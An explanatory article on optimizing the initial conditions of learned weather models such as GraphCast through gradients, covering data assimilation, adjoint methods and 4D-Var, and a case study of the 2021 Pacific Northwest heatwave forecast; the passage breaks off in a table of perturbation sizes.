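# Optimizing the initial conditions of learned weather models, and what it shows about manipulating forecasts

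## What is a forecast's initial condition, and why do small changes to it matter?

A weather forecast is a calculation that starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere, called the initial condition, and steps it forward in time. The initial condition is a global grid with values for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at each point and at many heights. Since 2024, meteorologists have used neural networks trained on past weather to work backwards from what the weather later did and find small changes to the initial condition that would have made the forecast better. The same calculation can find the changes that would most strengthen or weaken a predicted storm, so it could be used to manipulate forecasts as well as improve them.

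### From observations to an analysis

Forecasters estimate the initial condition from observations rather than measuring it directly. The observations come from satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships, buoys and balloons, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes in around 800 million of them a day, according to its *Reanalysis* (2026). The observations are unevenly spread and contain errors. Most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which forecasters have to infer conditions in the air.

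Forecasters fill the gaps with an earlier forecast. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes this procedure, called data assimilation, as a repeating cycle. A short forecast from the previous cycle gives a first guess, called the background. The centre compares the background with newly arrived observations and adjusts it. The adjusted state, called the analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at that moment and serves as the initial condition for the next forecast.

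The size of the adjustment depends on how much the centre trusts the background and the observations. For temperature two metres above the ground, ECMWF assumes a typical error of 1.5 K in the background and 2 K in an observation (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*). A difference of 1 K equals 1 °C. Suppose the background temperature at a grid point is 20 °C and a single thermometer there reads 23 °C. The observation then gets a weight of 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so the analysis moves 36% of the way from the background to the observation, to about 21.1 °C. The real scheme combines observations from the 50 nearest stations.

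For the atmosphere above the surface, ECMWF uses a more elaborate method called four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var. As ECMWF's *Fact sheet* outlines, 4D-Var repeatedly adjusts the start of a short forecast so that the forecast agrees better with observations made over a period of time. So optimizing an initial condition against later data is routine. The experiments with learned models extend the period from hours to days or weeks, and they fit the forecast to a finished record of the weather instead of raw observations.

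### ERA5, the stand-in for the truth

That record is usually ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A centre produces a reanalysis by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of old observations, which keeps the record consistent even though the forecasting system in use changed over those decades. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a grid of about 31 km. In most of the experiments, ERA5 is the models' training data, the source of the initial conditions, and the standard for judging the forecasts, so "forecast error" nearly always means distance from ERA5.

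ERA5 is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. When the storm Egon crossed the English Channel in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 m/s, but ERA5 has 32.7 m/s. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that ERA5's successor, ERA6, has 38.7 m/s. ECMWF expects to publish the first years of ERA6 towards the end of 2027.

Christensen and colleagues found an error in ERA5 by comparing it with six-hour forecasts from the learned model GraphCast for 2014–2016. At 06:00 universal time on about 7% of days, the two differed by up to 5 K over an area roughly 1,000 km across, centred on Addis Ababa. A cluster of Ethiopian weather stations often skips the 06:00 report and sends one at 09:00, around local noon, when the air is much warmer. The assimilation scheme compares that late reading with the 06:00 background. A quality check usually rejects the reading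 because it differs from the background by more than 7.5 °C. Occasionally the difference is small enough for the reading to be accepted, and because there are so few other stations nearby, it warms the analysis over a whole region.

ECMWF estimates the uncertainty of ERA5 by running several slightly altered assimilations in parallel and measuring how far they disagree. At Addis Ababa, the disagreement was larger when the error was larger, but it was only about half the size of the error. A forecast that moves closer to ERA5 has probably moved closer to the real weather, but the errors at Addis Ababa are a reason not to treat this as certain.

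### Physics-based and learned models

A model then has to advance the analysis in time. A physics-based model solves the equations for the motion and heating of air on a grid, and uses approximate formulas for anything too small for the grid to resolve, such as individual clouds. This takes a supercomputer. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) compared its own model with ECMWF's high-resolution system, which needed around an hour for a ten-day forecast.

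A learned weather model is a neural network and contains no such equations. It uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn one state of the atmosphere into a later one. During training, software adjusts the parameters until the outputs match decades of ERA5 as closely as possible. Once trained, GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialized chip. It was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based system on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time that Lam and colleagues checked. ECMWF now runs its own learned model alongside the physics-based one. According to ECMWF (2026), the aim is to combine their strengths, and there is no plan to replace the physics-based model.

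Learned models still need an initial condition, and the ones discussed here take it from an analysis made partly with a physics-based system. The relevant difference is that a neural network is differentiable from end to end, so standard software can calculate how the forecast changes with each input value.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. To go further, the forecaster feeds the output back in as the newest input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. In the full version, a state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 236 million numbers. The network has only 36.7 million parameters, which Lam and colleagues fitted to ERA5 data for 1979–2017. P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, atmospheric scientists who ran several of the main optimization experiments,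 mostly use a reduced version with 13 heights instead of 37 and a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator). That grid is far too coarse to show individual thunderstorms.

Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, takes a single state as input. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, trained four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so that a forecast could use as few passes as possible, since each pass adds some error. A 36-hour forecast, for example, takes one 24-hour step and two 6-hour steps (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024, *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*). Vonich and Hakim use only the 24-hour network, which covers ten days in ten passes. Pangu-Weather works on a quarter-degree grid with 13 heights, and unlike GraphCast it has no inputs for vertical wind or rainfall. Vonich and Hakim compute a change to the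 initial condition with GraphCast and then test whether it also improves Pangu-Weather's forecast.

### How a small error grows

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states drift apart until, some days later, they have quite different weather. While the difference is still small it grows roughly exponentially. If *e*₀ is the initial error and *T* the time it takes to double, then after a time *t* the error is

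*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

An error of 0.1 K that doubles every day grows to 0.2 K after one day, 0.8 K after three days and 3.2 K after five. The formula gives 102 K after ten days, but the actual error levels off long before then, because two forecasts cannot differ by much more than two unrelated days at the same time of year do. Halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only one day, and cutting it to an eighth extends it by three.

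In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) added random noise to GraphCast's starting pressure-height field and compared twenty of the altered forecasts with their unaltered versions. The noise was about a quarter the size of ECMWF's typical analysis error. The differences between the forecasts shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from around day 3 until they levelled off. Earlier work had found a similar rate in Pangu-Weather.

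Random errors shrink at first because the model damps out most of them, leaving only the part that happens to match a growing weather pattern. A change designed to match such a pattern loses much less of its size. The doubling time of random errors is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate change of the same size could do.

Learned models may also not get the growth of very small errors right. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grow quickly where air rises and water vapour condenses, then spread to larger scales and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Whether this growth limits useful forecasts to about two weeks is disputed. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several learned models and found none that reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early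 growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that rapid growth emerges as the time step gets shorter, and that the 1-hour version of Pangu-Weather comes close to the growth in a physics-based model. A learned model's sensitivity to its starting state therefore depends on how the model was built as well as on the atmosphere.

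### Analysis error, model error and what counts as small

A forecast can be wrong because of analysis error or model error. Analysis error is the difference between the analysis and the true atmosphere. Model error is the forecast error that would remain even with a perfect analysis, because the model predicts changes in the weather imperfectly.

Changing the initial condition can compensate for an error in either the starting state or the model. For example, if a model cools a region by 0.2 K too much each day, its day-5 forecast will be 1 K too cold even from a perfect initial condition. If the region starts 1 K too warm, the day-5 forecast comes out right, although the starting state is now wrong and the model is no better. So a better forecast is not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from a more accurate starting state, as Vonich and Hakim (2026) point out in *Distinguishing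 Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. This problem is much older than learned models and also affects 4D-Var.

The natural standard for judging the size of a change is the analysis error. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical maximum of this error at about 1 K for temperature and 1 m/s for wind, in line with measurements from weather balloons and from instruments dropped by aircraft. The paper treats these values as a reasonable lower bound on the initial condition's uncertainty, and the Ethiopian error shows that a surface analysis can be several times worse. A "small" change is therefore one of no more than roughly 1 K or 1 m/s at any one place. A forecaster could not reject such a change on size alone, since the original analysis may well be off by as much. The forecaster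 might still detect it from its pattern, because a change can be modest at every point and yet have a shape across the globe that ordinary analysis errors never take.

These experiments mostly score a forecast with a single number, the loss. GraphCast's loss is a weighted mean squared error. It averages the squared difference between the forecast and ERA5 over every variable, place, height and time step, with more weight on some variables and heights than on others. Because the differences are squared, a percentage cut in the loss is larger than the matching cut in the typical error, which is the square root of the loss. A 90% cut in the loss leaves a tenth of the squared error, and since the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, the typical error falls by about 68%. A 50% cut in the loss lowers the typical error by about 29%, and a 20% cut lowers it by about 11%. When the typical error doubles,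 the loss quadruples.

Even after that discount, the effects are large. Using the later weather, Vonich and Hakim have found changes about as big as ordinary analysis error that remove most of the loss from a ten-day forecast of a past period. They aimed at the weather that happened, but the mathematics doesn't require the target to be true. This raises the question of whether a tiny, well-chosen change can also spoil a forecast, or redirect it towards weather that never comes.

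## How is an initial condition optimized through a learned weather model?

Optimizing an initial condition is much like training a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights. To optimize an initial condition, a researcher freezes the weights and uses the same software to adjust the input instead. The result is a starting state from which this model would have made a better forecast of this particular stretch of weather. The calculation needs a record of the weather that followed, so it works only in hindsight.

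### The basic loop

The idea came from image recognition, where researchers altered an input picture step by step to find out what a trained network responds to. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, applied it to GraphCast. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

1. Run GraphCast from the current initial condition to the end of the optimization window. In the first round, the initial condition is unaltered ERA5.
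2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 and compute the loss.
3. With the weights frozen, trace the loss back through every six-hour step of the forecast to get its gradient with respect to each input value.
4. Change the input values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then start again from step 1.

In its simplest form, the update in step 4 is

**x**ᵢ₊₁ = **x**ᵢ − *η* ∂*L*/∂**x**ᵢ

Here **x**ᵢ is the initial condition after *i* rounds, *L* is the loss, and *η* is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The gradient ∂*L*/∂**x**ᵢ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the update subtracts it. Adding it instead would make the forecast worse.

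The optimization changes both of GraphCast's input states. On the one-degree grid, each state has 83 values at each of 65,160 points, so the two together have about 10.8 million adjustable numbers. Vonich and Hakim keep the terrain, coastlines and incoming sunlight fixed. If a step pushes humidity or rainfall slightly below zero, they reset it to zero, which has a negligible effect on the results.

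### The loss

Vonich and Hakim use the same loss that Google DeepMind used to train GraphCast:

*L* = 1/(*N* × *G*) × Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ⱼ *w*ⱼ *a*ᵢ (*f*ₜᵢⱼ − *y*ₜᵢⱼ)²

- *t* counts the six-hour steps in the window, and there are *N* of them.
- *i* counts the grid points, and there are *G* of them.
- *j* stands for one variable at one height, such as temperature at 850 hPa.
- *f* is the forecast value and *y* the ERA5 value for the same time, place and variable.
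- *a*ᵢ is the area of the grid cell relative to the average. Grid points crowd together near the poles, and without this factor the polar regions would count for too much.
- *s*ⱼ is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hour changes, which puts kelvins and metres per second on a common scale. If a temperature typically changes by 2 K in six hours, an error of 2 K counts as 1 and an error of 4 K counts as 4.
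- *w*ⱼ is a weight for importance.

Lam and colleagues set the weights in the loss. For the six variables above the surface, the weight is proportional to the pressure at each height, so the air at 1,000 hPa counts twice as much as the air at 500 hPa. Each of these variables has a total weight of 1, as does temperature two metres above the ground. Sea-level pressure, rainfall and each of the two components of surface wind have a weight of 0.1. The weights total 7.4, so rainfall accounts for little more than 1% of them, and a forecast can have a far lower loss without predicting rain much better.

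The loss weights every time step in the window equally, but in practice the last days account for most of its value because forecast errors grow with time and are squared.

### Passing the gradient back

The software finds the gradient by applying the chain rule from the end of the forecast to the start. It first calculates how a small change in the last forecast state would affect the loss, which follows from the formula above. It then calculates how a change in the previous state would affect the last one, multiplies the two results, and moves back another step. At each step it adds the contribution from that step's error. For a ten-day forecast, it goes back through the whole network 40 times.

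One such backward pass gives the sensitivity of the loss to all 10.8 million inputs. Changing the inputs one at a time and rerunning the forecast for each would take about 20 years at a minute per forecast.

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, so longer windows require more memory. A common remedy, which Lam and colleagues used in training, is to store only some of these results and recompute the rest as needed. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) used the same remedy in NeuralGCM, a model that combines conventional equations for air flow with a neural network for other processes. Even so, halving the grid spacing from 2.8 to 1.4 degrees meant moving from a graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory to one with 40 GB.

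### A worked example

Imagine an atmosphere with a single number to adjust. A change *δ* to the initial condition changes the forecast by 4*δ*, and the forecast is currently too low by 2. The remaining error is 2 − 4*δ*. Let the loss be half its square:

*L* = ½ (2 − 4*δ*)²

The gradient is −4 × (2 − 4*δ*), which is −8 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step changes the initial condition by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.

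| Steps taken | Change to the initial condition | Remaining forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.016 |

Each step removes 80% of the remaining error, and the change approaches 0.5, which is enough to correct an error of 2 because the change grows fourfold during the forecast.

A single gradient gives only the slope of the loss at the starting point. This shows which way to push and how sensitive the forecast is, but not how far to go. In the example, the loss starts at 2 and initially falls by 8 for each unit of change, so a straight-line extrapolation would put it at zero after a change of 0.25, but half the error remains at that point. In a real model, the best direction also shifts as the forecast changes, so the gradient has to be recomputed. Optimizing an initial condition takes hundreds of gradients, though a sensitivity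 study may need only one.

In this example, the search diverges if the learning rate is above 0.125, because each step overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. Longer forecasts need a smaller learning rate. If this forecast ran twice as long and the change grew sixteenfold, the limit would drop to about 0.008.

### Why direction matters more than size

Suppose the atmosphere has 100 independent patterns of change instead of one. One pattern grows fourfold during the forecast, and the other 99 shrink by half. A random change of total size 0.5 (the square root of the summed squares) is spread over all 100 patterns, and on average only a hundredth of its squared size falls on the one that grows. Its typical effect on the forecast is

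0.5 × √[(4² + 99 × 0.5²) / 100] ≈ 0.32

So the random change has shrunk. A change of the same size entirely along the growing pattern moves the forecast by 0.5 × 4 = 2, about six times as much.

If the forecast continues for a second period of the same length, the random change has an effect of about 0.8 and the chosen change has an effect of 8. The random change shrinks before it grows, like the noise that Vonich and Hakim added to GraphCast's starting state. The factor of six is particular to this example because the real atmosphere has many growing patterns, but the direction of a change can matter more than its size there too.

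The gradient leads in that direction because it multiplies each pattern's forecast error by the pattern's growth. If the forecast is also too low by 2 along one of the shrinking patterns, the first step along that pattern is only 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05, compared with 0.4 along the growing pattern. The early steps therefore change the initial condition mostly along patterns that grow.

This preference fades if the loop keeps running. Correcting an error of 2 along a shrinking pattern requires a change of 4 to the initial condition, and after 100 steps the loop has made about 2.9 of that change. A long optimization can therefore add large changes to the initial condition that improve the forecast only slightly.

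A related problem occurs in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim point out in November 2026 that the network quickly damps small-scale noise in its input. Noise that vanishes in the first six hours hardly affects the loss, so the optimization does little to remove it. They now penalize changes that vary sharply between neighboring grid points.

### Adam and the growing window

Plain gradient steps work badly with millions of inputs, because a learning rate that is safe for the most sensitive inputs is far too small for the rest. Vonich and Hakim use Adam, a standard method from neural-network training. For each input value, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, *m*, and a running average of their squares, *v*. Apart from a correction in the early rounds, the update is

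*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ − *η* *m*ᵢ / (√*v*ᵢ + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In each round, *m* keeps 90% of its old value and *v* keeps 99.9%. An input whose gradient stays about the same moves by roughly *η* per round, whether the gradient is large or small. An input whose gradient keeps changing sign barely moves. One drawback is that an input with little influence on the forecast can move as far as an important one.

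The learning rate is 0.001. In the 2024 version, Vonich and Hakim lowered it to 0.0001 for windows longer than 14 days, ran up to 100 rounds, and fitted the whole window at once.

Fitting a whole window at once becomes harder as the window grows. Over a day or two, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so following the gradient downhill leads to the minimum. Beyond about five days, the loss has many separate valleys and flat stretches. If a forecast puts a storm slightly too far west, moving it a little east increases its overlap with the real storm and reduces the squared error. But if the two storms don't overlap at all, a small move barely changes the error, and the gradient doesn't indicate where the storm belongs.

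Vonich and Hakim therefore changed the procedure for their 2026 study of longer forecasts. They start with a 2-day window, which is long enough for the forecast error to become distinct from the analysis error. After a set number of rounds, they extend the window by 3 days and continue from the best initial condition so far. Because the shorter forecast already fits, the storms in the added days are usually close enough to the right place for the gradient to be useful. Vonich and Hakim chose the 3-day extension by trial, and they note that Swanson and colleagues used a similar scheme for 4D-Var in 1998.

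The windows range from 2 to 32 days in 3-day increments. Windows shorter than 10 days get 100 rounds each, those between 10 and 20 days get 50, and those of 20 days or longer get 25. The total is 575 forecasts, or 27,400 six-hour steps, each of which the software computes forwards and then traces backwards. This takes about 4 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU whose 80 GB of memory limits the windows to 32 days.

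Longer windows require finer adjustments to the initial condition, and therefore more numerical precision. With 32-bit numbers (about seven significant digits), Vonich and Hakim saw diminishing returns after 14 days. They used 64-bit numbers for the 32-day windows.

In a 2-day window, 2 input states are adjusted to match 8 forecast states, so there are a quarter as many adjustable numbers as target numbers. In a 32-day window, the ratio is 1.6%. This makes it harder to fit the longer window closely just by having many numbers to adjust. However, neighbouring weather values are closely related, so the target contains far fewer independent values than the raw count.

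### Adjoint models

Meteorologists computed gradients of this kind long before learned weather models existed. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) describes the method. A programmer first linearizes the forecast model around one particular forecast. The resulting code, called the tangent linear model, is mathematically a large matrix that converts a small change in the input into the approximate change in the output. The adjoint model is the transpose of that matrix, and it converts a gradient with respect to the final state into one with respect to the initial state. The backward pass through GraphCast performs the same conversion.

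Errico contrasts the adjoint method with the older practice of changing something in the initial condition and running the model again. A rerun shows how one change affects every aspect of the forecast, while an adjoint run approximates how every possible small change affects one aspect. That aspect can be a forecast error, but Errico also lists the central pressure of a cyclone, the strength of a front and the total rainfall over a region.

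Adjoint models are hard to write, especially for processes that switch on and off, such as condensation, and many simplify or omit the heating that condensation causes. They are also accurate only while a change stays small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Errico found them useful for changes as large as the uncertainty in the initial condition, at least on larger scales and where moisture is not the driving factor. Vonich and Hakim put the practical limit at forecasts of about five days.

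### 4D-Var

The most important use of adjoints is in 4D-Var, the method ECMWF uses to make its analyses. According to Bonavita and Lean (2021), in *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction*, Le Dimet and Talagrand introduced it to meteorology in the mid-1980s. ECMWF put it into daily use in 1997. Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn (2019), in *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather*, write the quantity that 4D-Var minimizes as

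*J* = *J*_b + *J*_o

where *J*_o measures the misfit to the observations and *J*_b measures how far the new initial condition departs from the background forecast. Both terms take account of the expected errors, and under suitable assumptions a lower *J* means a more probable state of the atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim's loss has a counterpart to *J*_o, with ERA5 in place of the observations, but none to *J*_b, so no term penalizes large or implausible changes. In the toy example, suppose the background has an expected error of 0.5 along every pattern and the forecast target has an expected error of 1. Adding a background term then reduces the best change along the growing pattern only from 0.5 to 0.4, but reduces it along the shrinking pattern from 4 to about 0.24. The changes to GraphCast's input presumably stay modest because the search starts at ERA5 and takes a limited number of small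 steps.

4D-Var has always required a lot of computation, because each iteration runs both the forecast model and its adjoint. ECMWF made it feasible by doing most of the iterations with a linearized model on a coarser grid and returning to the full model only occasionally. The assimilation window was 6 hours at first and later 12.

### Key analysis errors

In the 1990s, researchers at ECMWF and elsewhere applied the same tools to forecasts that had gone wrong. Rabier, Klinker and colleagues (*Sensitivity of forecast errors to initial conditions*, 1996) used an adjoint model to trace two-day forecast errors back to the analysis. They computed one gradient, scaled it largely by trial and error, and added it to the initial condition.

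In *Estimation of Key Analysis Errors Using the Adjoint Technique*, Klinker and colleagues (1998) extended the single-gradient method to a three-step optimization, computing a new gradient at each step. They called the result "key analysis errors", meaning the part of the analysis error that causes most of the forecast error. In their case study, the corrected analysis agreed better with the available observations and produced a substantially better forecast. Further steps did not seem to help, partly because of the approximations in the linearized model. In *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations*, Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004) add that more iterations amplify noise along the shrinking patterns, as in the toy example.

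Isaksen and colleagues describe a two-day forecast from the winter of 2001–02 that was wrong by up to 12 K east of Japan, at an altitude of about 3.5 km. Changing the initial temperature over Japan by 1.2 K was enough to correct it. The change grew tenfold in two days, whereas an error that doubles every day grows only fourfold. The researchers also tested whether such changes match the actual errors in the analysis, and concluded that in detail they do not.

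### Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations

Another line of work looked for the change that would do the most harm. The standard tool was the singular vector, the pattern that grows fastest according to the linearized model. Because that model is linear, the pattern has the same shape whether the change is tiny or large. Mu, Duan and Wang (2003), in *Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications*, dropped the linear approximation. Their conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation is the change *u* that maximizes

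‖*M*(*U* + *u*) − *M*(*U*)‖, subject to ‖*u*‖ ≤ *δ*

Here *U* is the original initial condition, *M* is the full forecast model, the double bars denote size, and *δ* is the largest change allowed. The equation defines the change, of size at most *δ*, that moves the forecast furthest from the forecast made from *U*.

Mu and colleagues tried it on a simple model of El Niño with two variables, the surface temperature of the eastern Pacific and the depth of its warm layer. Their optimal change of size 0.10 grew into an El Niño within a year, but a singular vector of the same size did not. With a size limit of 0.20, they also tried many random changes, and none moved the forecast as far as the optimal ones.

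The budget limits the size of the change from the start, which Vonich and Hakim's method does not guarantee. Mu and colleagues also push the forecast away from its original course, while Vonich and Hakim pull it towards a known outcome. Still, the calculations are similar enough that the same software can do both. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) finds conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations in FuXi, another learned weather model, by starting from a random change and improving it with gradients from the network.

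### What learned models changed

None of the basic ideas is new, then. Learned models have mainly made them cheap and easy to apply.

The 575 forecasts behind one 32-day optimization cover 6,850 days of simulated weather. ECMWF's physics-based system takes about an hour to simulate ten days, so the forward runs alone would occupy a supercomputer for four weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because ECMWF's grid is about ten times finer in each direction, but long run times are why earlier researchers usually stopped after one gradient or a few steps. GraphCast is fast enough for Vonich and Hakim to run the full nonlinear model in every round and compute a new gradient around each new forecast, which lets them extend the optimization window from hours or a few days to weeks.

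They also don't need to write an adjoint. Neural networks consist of simple operations with known derivatives, and the software that trains them already contains the code for the backward pass. Higgs (2026) notes that computing the gradient of a neural network's output with respect to its inputs, a common way of explaining that output, is essentially an adjoint sensitivity calculation. But the model's publisher has to release a version that can compute gradients. Pangu-Weather's official release can only make forecasts, which is one reason Vonich and Hakim use it to test changes rather than to find them.

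Physics-based models are also starting to compute gradients automatically. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes a regional physics-based model written for this purpose in the same software framework as GraphCast. Its developers traced gradients back through 100 time steps with all the physical processes active. The gradients are approximate. Where the model has a switch, such as between rain and no rain, the backward pass follows only the branch that the forecast took, so it misses the effect of changes that would flip the switch. Automatic differentiation does not remove this long-standing problem with adjoints.

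This problem is smaller for GraphCast's gradients because the network is smooth. But the gradients describe how the network responds to a change, and the atmosphere may respond differently. Learned models also tend to blur small-scale weather, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the models' faults affect their method.

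## What did optimization do to the forecast of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?

Vonich and Hakim first tried their method on the heatwave of June 2021 in western Canada and the north-western United States. GraphCast's ten-day forecast from 20 June had missed the heatwave, and they wanted to find how small a change to the initial condition would have made the model predict it.

### The event

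The heatwave lasted from about 25 June to 2 July. On 29 June, the town of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above the Canadian record before the heatwave. A wildfire destroyed much of the town the next day. White, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021*, report that temperatures were up to 16–20 °C above normal over a wide area and many places beat their all-time records by more than 5 °C. More than 1,400 people died, according to Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*.

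The version of GraphCast in this experiment was trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2015, which included neither the 2021 heatwave nor much like it. *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events* gives an average maximum of 39.5 °C on 29 June for a region around the border between British Columbia and Washington State. Over the previous decade, the daily maximum there in the three hottest months averaged 23.4 °C, with a standard deviation of 4.5 °C, so the peak was 3.6 standard deviations above the average.

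The heat built up under a ridge, an area where the pressure surfaces lie unusually high. Air under a ridge sinks, which warms it and clears the sky. A trough is the opposite, and usually brings cooler, cloudier weather.

This ridge began with storms on the other side of the Pacific. Between 19 and 21 June, a low-pressure system strengthened off the Kamchatka Peninsula in eastern Russia and drew cold air south, while a weaker one east of Japan sent warm, moist air north. The contrast produced a strong jet stream, which extended eastwards and had begun to buckle into a ridge by 24 June. White and colleagues traced 63 parcels of air back over four days and found that they had warmed by about 18 K. About 14 K came from heat added first by condensing water vapour over the eastern Pacific and the Alaskan coast, and then by the sunlit ground. The other 4 K came from compression as the air sank.

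A forecast therefore had to get several distant storms and their moisture right to get the heat right. Vonich and Hakim's forecasts started on 20 June, while the first of those storms was still developing.

### How other forecasts did

Forecasting centres usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different initial conditions. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is. In the table, the entries for ECMWF's long-range ensemble and the combined US–Canadian ensemble come from White and colleagues. Those for ECMWF's medium-range ensemble come from *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (Leach, Roberts and colleagues, 2024).

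| Start of forecast | Days before the 29 June peak | System | Forecast for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 19 | ECMWF long-range | Raised probability of extreme heat |
| 14 June | 15 | ECMWF long-range | Extreme heat somewhere in the region in up to 70% of members, with the ridge typically too far west |
| 18 June | 11 | US–Canadian | First sign of a heatwave, on average a moderate one |
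| 18 June | 11 | ECMWF medium-range | Observed peak only just within the range of the ensemble |
| 20 June | 9 | GraphCast, from ERA5 | A trough in place of the ridge |
| 21 June | 8 | US–Canadian | Extreme heatwave, with high confidence |
| 22 June | 7 | ECMWF medium-range | Observed peak matched by many members |
| 25 June | 4 | US–Canadian | Very good, though often 1–3 °C below the observed records |

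In the long-range forecasts, "extreme" means hotter than 95% of past values for the time of year. The heatwave was far hotter than that threshold, and no member of any long-range forecast started before 17 June was as hot as the real event.

The 18 June ensemble is the closest precedent for the optimization. Leach and colleagues enlarged it from the usual 51 members to 251 to get firmer statistics for their study of how much climate change had contributed to the heatwave. The member nearest to the observed peak reproduced the main features of the event 11 days ahead. So a physics-based model could predict the heatwave from a slightly altered initial condition, without any optimization. But nobody could have picked out that member on 18 June. Leach and colleagues chose it by its peak temperature between 26 and 30 June, and a member can match the observed peak on the wrong day. ECMWF's ensemble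 also randomly varies the model's physics, so the member's success may not be due entirely to its initial condition.

Leach and colleagues call the event well predicted, but Oertel, in *Everything hits at once*, writes that ensembles substantially underestimated it more than seven days ahead. Both descriptions fit the table, because one hot member in 251 shows that a heatwave is possible but does not make it likely. Leach and colleagues date the main improvement in the forecasts to around 21 June, when many ensemble members first carried a plume of moist Pacific air far enough inland. GraphCast's forecast started a day earlier.

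Learned models also had difficulty forecasting the heatwave far ahead. Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, tested eight of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and found that their forecasts of the heatwave were accurate only at lead times under seven days, about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based model. When Pasche and colleagues compared three learned models with ECMWF's main forecast, GraphCast and the ECMWF forecast often had the smallest errors, especially at short lead times. GraphCast's failure at nine or ten days was therefore not unusual, and it left a large error for the optimization to remove.

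### The global and regional optimizations

The control forecast, which started from unaltered ERA5, put a trough where the ridge formed, so it got the weather pattern wrong as well as the temperature. Vonich and Hakim then optimized the initial condition in two ways, both over a ten-day window. According to NVIDIA, 100 updates took about 20 minutes on one A100.

The global optimization used GraphCast's ordinary training loss, which counts errors everywhere on Earth and does not single out the heatwave. An area of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 degrees of longitude around 50°N covers about 0.3% of the globe, so errors in an area that size contribute little to the total. The optimization still cut the ten-day loss over the Pacific Northwest by about 85%, and the forecast now had a ridge there. The heatwave appeared because the optimization had corrected the large-scale weather pattern that produced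 it.

The regional optimization counted only errors over the Pacific Northwest and cut the loss there by over 90%. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reported a cut of roughly 94% in its article on the published paper. An 85% cut in the loss lowers the typical error by about 61%, and a 94% cut lowers it by about 76%.

Aiming at one region gives a better result there because the optimization no longer has to compromise. Suppose a change *δ* moves the forecast for the region by 4*δ*, and the region is too low by 2. Suppose the same change also adds an error of 3*δ* to a correct forecast somewhere else. A global loss is then proportional to

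(2 − 4*δ*)² + (3*δ*)²

The best *δ* is 0.32, which removes 87% of the squared error in the region and leaves an error of 0.96 elsewhere. A regional loss contains only the first term, so the best *δ* is then 0.5, which removes the region's error completely but raises the error elsewhere to 1.5. Regional optimization can increase the error outside its target area by any amount if doing so reduces the error inside it.

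During the first day, the optimized forecast was slightly worse than the control, partly because of the scoring. The loss measures distance from ERA5, and the control starts from ERA5, so the control has no error at the start. Any change to the initial condition creates an error there, even if it brings the starting state closer to the real atmosphere. Optimization can still reduce the total loss because the last few days dominate it. Vonich and Hakim note in their November 2026 paper that the older key-analysis-error corrections also often made the first 12 hours of a forecast worse.

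### The size of the changes

Most of the changes to the initial condition were very small. Half of the temperature values changed by less than 0.05 K. The table gives the largest changes for three of the variables.

| Quantity | Largest change | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.81 K | Typical maximum analysis error: about 1 K |
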